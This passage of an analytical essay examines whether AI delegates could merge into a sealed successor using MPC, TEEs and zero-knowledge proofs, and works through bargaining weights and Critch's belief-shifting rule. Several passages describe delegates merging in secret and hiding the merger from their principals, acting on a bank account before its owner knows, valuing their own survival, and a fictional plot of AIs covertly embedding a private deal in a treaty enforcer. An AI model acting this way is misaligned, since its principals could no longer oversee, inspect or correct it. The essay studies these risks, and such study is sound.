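In principle, cryptography does not limit merging. *Cryptographically Secure Computation* (Shen, Varia and colleagues, 2015) compares MPC protocols to compilers that work for any function, and each step of a successor's thinking is a very large function.

The overhead has been falling. Between 2024 and 2026, the reported time to run BERT-base under homomorphic encryption and MPC fell by a factor of about seven. At that rate, a 30,000-fold slowdown would shrink to a tenfold one in about eight years. This extrapolation is optimistic because some of the improvement may have come from faster chips, which speed up unprotected models too, and because a successor would be far larger than BERT-base.

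Delegates far more capable than people might find better protocols, design safer chips and test both more thoroughly. They might also rebuild themselves so that other AIs could read their values. Some writers expect competition to encourage this, because AIs that can merge would have an advantage over those that can't.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out, however, that general advances in AI may not fix bargaining failures like the one Myerson and Satterthwaite described, because these come from the parties' incentives rather than a lack of skill. As AI systems improve, their incentives to keep information private are likely to limit communication more than technical difficulty does.

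A full merger could also remove much of the need for secrecy between AIs that own their hardware and answer to nobody. Delegates hide things from each other because they are rivals, and after merging there would be no rival left. Only the bargaining beforehand would have to be secret, and the successor could run on its own machines with the same security as any other valuable computer. But Ana and Ben would still have separate interests after their delegates merged, and if the successor ran without special protection in Ben's house, he could read Ana's secrets.

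Sealing the successor would address this, but it would also hide the merger from the principals, so tools that let delegates cooperate without merging could also help them merge in secret. For example, Ana's and Ben's delegates could put everything they knew into one sealed program and tell their principals only that they had reached a deal about gardening.

The fictional scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* includes a plot of this kind. Three rival AIs agree to divide up outer space. They then design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms control treaty between nations, and secretly make it enforce their own deal too. One of the three tells the White House about the deal, but the other two don't tell the governments they work with. Even the three AIs aren't entirely sure they built their terms into Consensus-1 correctly. The story illustrates how a machine built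 for a public agreement could also carry out a private one, though it isn't evidence, and the three AIs remain separate after the deal.

### Slower than its rivals and closed to its principals

A protected successor would have to compete with unprotected AIs. If two equal delegates pool their computers and protection makes computation k times slower, their successor can do 2/k times as much thinking as one unprotected delegate. In a TEE with k = 1.03, that is 1.94 times as much, so merging still gives the successor an advantage. With k = 750, as for MPC with a dealer, it is less than 0.3% as much, and 750 equal delegates would have to merge to match one unprotected delegate. Even then, the successor would be slower than that delegate on problems where each step depends on the one before.

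Merging has other advantages, such as an end to haggling, but these would rarely make up for such a large handicap. The argument from competition is therefore strong against successors that rely on cryptography but weak against those in TEEs. It is also weaker where speed matters less, such as when the successor manages a forest and makes a few decisions a year. Partial merging largely avoids the problem because only the joint calculation needs protection.

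The principals' inability to inspect a successor is harder to overcome. Ana can learn most of what she needs to know about a program that can only name a plan by checking its code in a TEE, but she would learn very little from the code of a successor whose behaviour depends on billions of learned parameters. Strict limits on its output wouldn't help much either, because a successor in charge of all her affairs must be able to do many different things.

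A sensible principal would therefore refuse to authorise a sealed successor, but refusing only stops a delegate that needs permission. If Ana's delegate already controls her bank account, it can transfer the money before she finds out, unless a separate program requires her signature for every payment above $100. How far delegates could merge in secret depends on how much control their principals have already given them.

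### What secrecy tools remove and what they leave

| Barrier to merging | Effect of secrecy tools |
|---|---|
| Checking a promise means reading the other side's code | Removed, if the parties can state the promise precisely |
| Proving one fact reveals others | Removed, where reliable evidence exists |
| Computing with joint data exposes the data | Removed, apart from what results and actions reveal |
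| Nobody can prove that they have kept nothing back | Remains |
| Values have no usable form | Remains |
| The parties disagree about the weights | Remains, although they can hide the figures they bargain with |
| The parties have different beliefs | Remains, although they can hide the beliefs |
| The principals can't inspect or dismiss the successor | Remains, and sealing the successor makes it worse |

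The remaining barriers affect limited deals less. Ana and Ben can score a short list of plans without fully describing their values, and neither has to give up a private bank account to share a gardener.

One apparent barrier is easy to remove without any secrecy tools. Ana's delegate wants things to go well for Ana, and Ben's wants them to go well for Ben. If each describes its goal as "my principal should do well", a successor can't simply adopt both, because it isn't clear whom "my" refers to. Names fix this:

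U = w · (how well Ana does) + (1 − w) · (how well Ben does)

The same approach works for a delegate that values its own survival, since the sum can include a weighted term for keeping that particular delegate running. The delegate might not accept that a copy inside the successor counts as survival, but that depends on its values and has nothing to do with secrecy.

The delegates still have to bargain over w, and the scale of each utility function matters just as much. If Ana's delegate multiplied all its scores by ten, it would make the same choices for her, but her preferences would count ten times as much in the sum. The delegates could agree to keep every score between 0 and 10 and use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they had done so, but Ben's delegate could still exaggerate his preferences within that range by entering 0, 0 and 10.

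A weighted sum can also produce extreme results. If Ana and Ben each value every extra dollar as much as the last, a successor dividing money between them gives all of it to Ana when w is above one half and all of it to Ben when w is below. The delegates could bargain over the odds and then draw w by lot, but one principal would still end up with nothing. With a badly chosen weight, Ana might lose a few Saturdays with the gardener in a limited deal, but she could lose everything she owns in a full merger.

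### When the parties believe different things

Fixed weights work poorly when the parties disagree about the facts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derived a rule for shifting the weights, and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a cake. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake none of them has seen. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green.

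If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy. A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the same person every time.

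Under Critch's rule, the robot multiplies each person's weight by the probability they gave to what it then observed:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability given to the observation

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it, so she gets all of it.

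Critch and Russell prove that a policy must follow this rule, for some pair of starting weights, if no other policy could make one party better off without making the other worse off. The robot must also use each party's own beliefs to judge how good an action is for that party. If both parties have the same beliefs, the weights never shift, and the rule becomes the ordinary weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi recommended.

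The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs when they build the robot. If their beliefs were private, they could enter them into a secure protocol, but they might lie. Suppose Alice claims to be only 50% sure that the cake is red. If it is red, her weight is 0.25 against Bob's 0.05, and she still gets all of it. If it is green, her weight is 0.25 against his 0.45, which is close enough for the robot to split the cake. By her true beliefs, she expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, instead of the 27 she would expect if she reported honestly. Bob expects only 18, which is less than the 20 he would get if the robot always split the cake.

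Critch and Russell suggest future research on how to help principals share information, perhaps by adjusting the weights in return. They also note that the parties must still be willing to honour the agreement after the robot has settled their bet. When the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather go back to sharing it. He can't if the robot already has the cake and neither of them can overrule it, but if he and Alice have only a joint policy and the cake is in his kitchen, someone has to make him hand it over.
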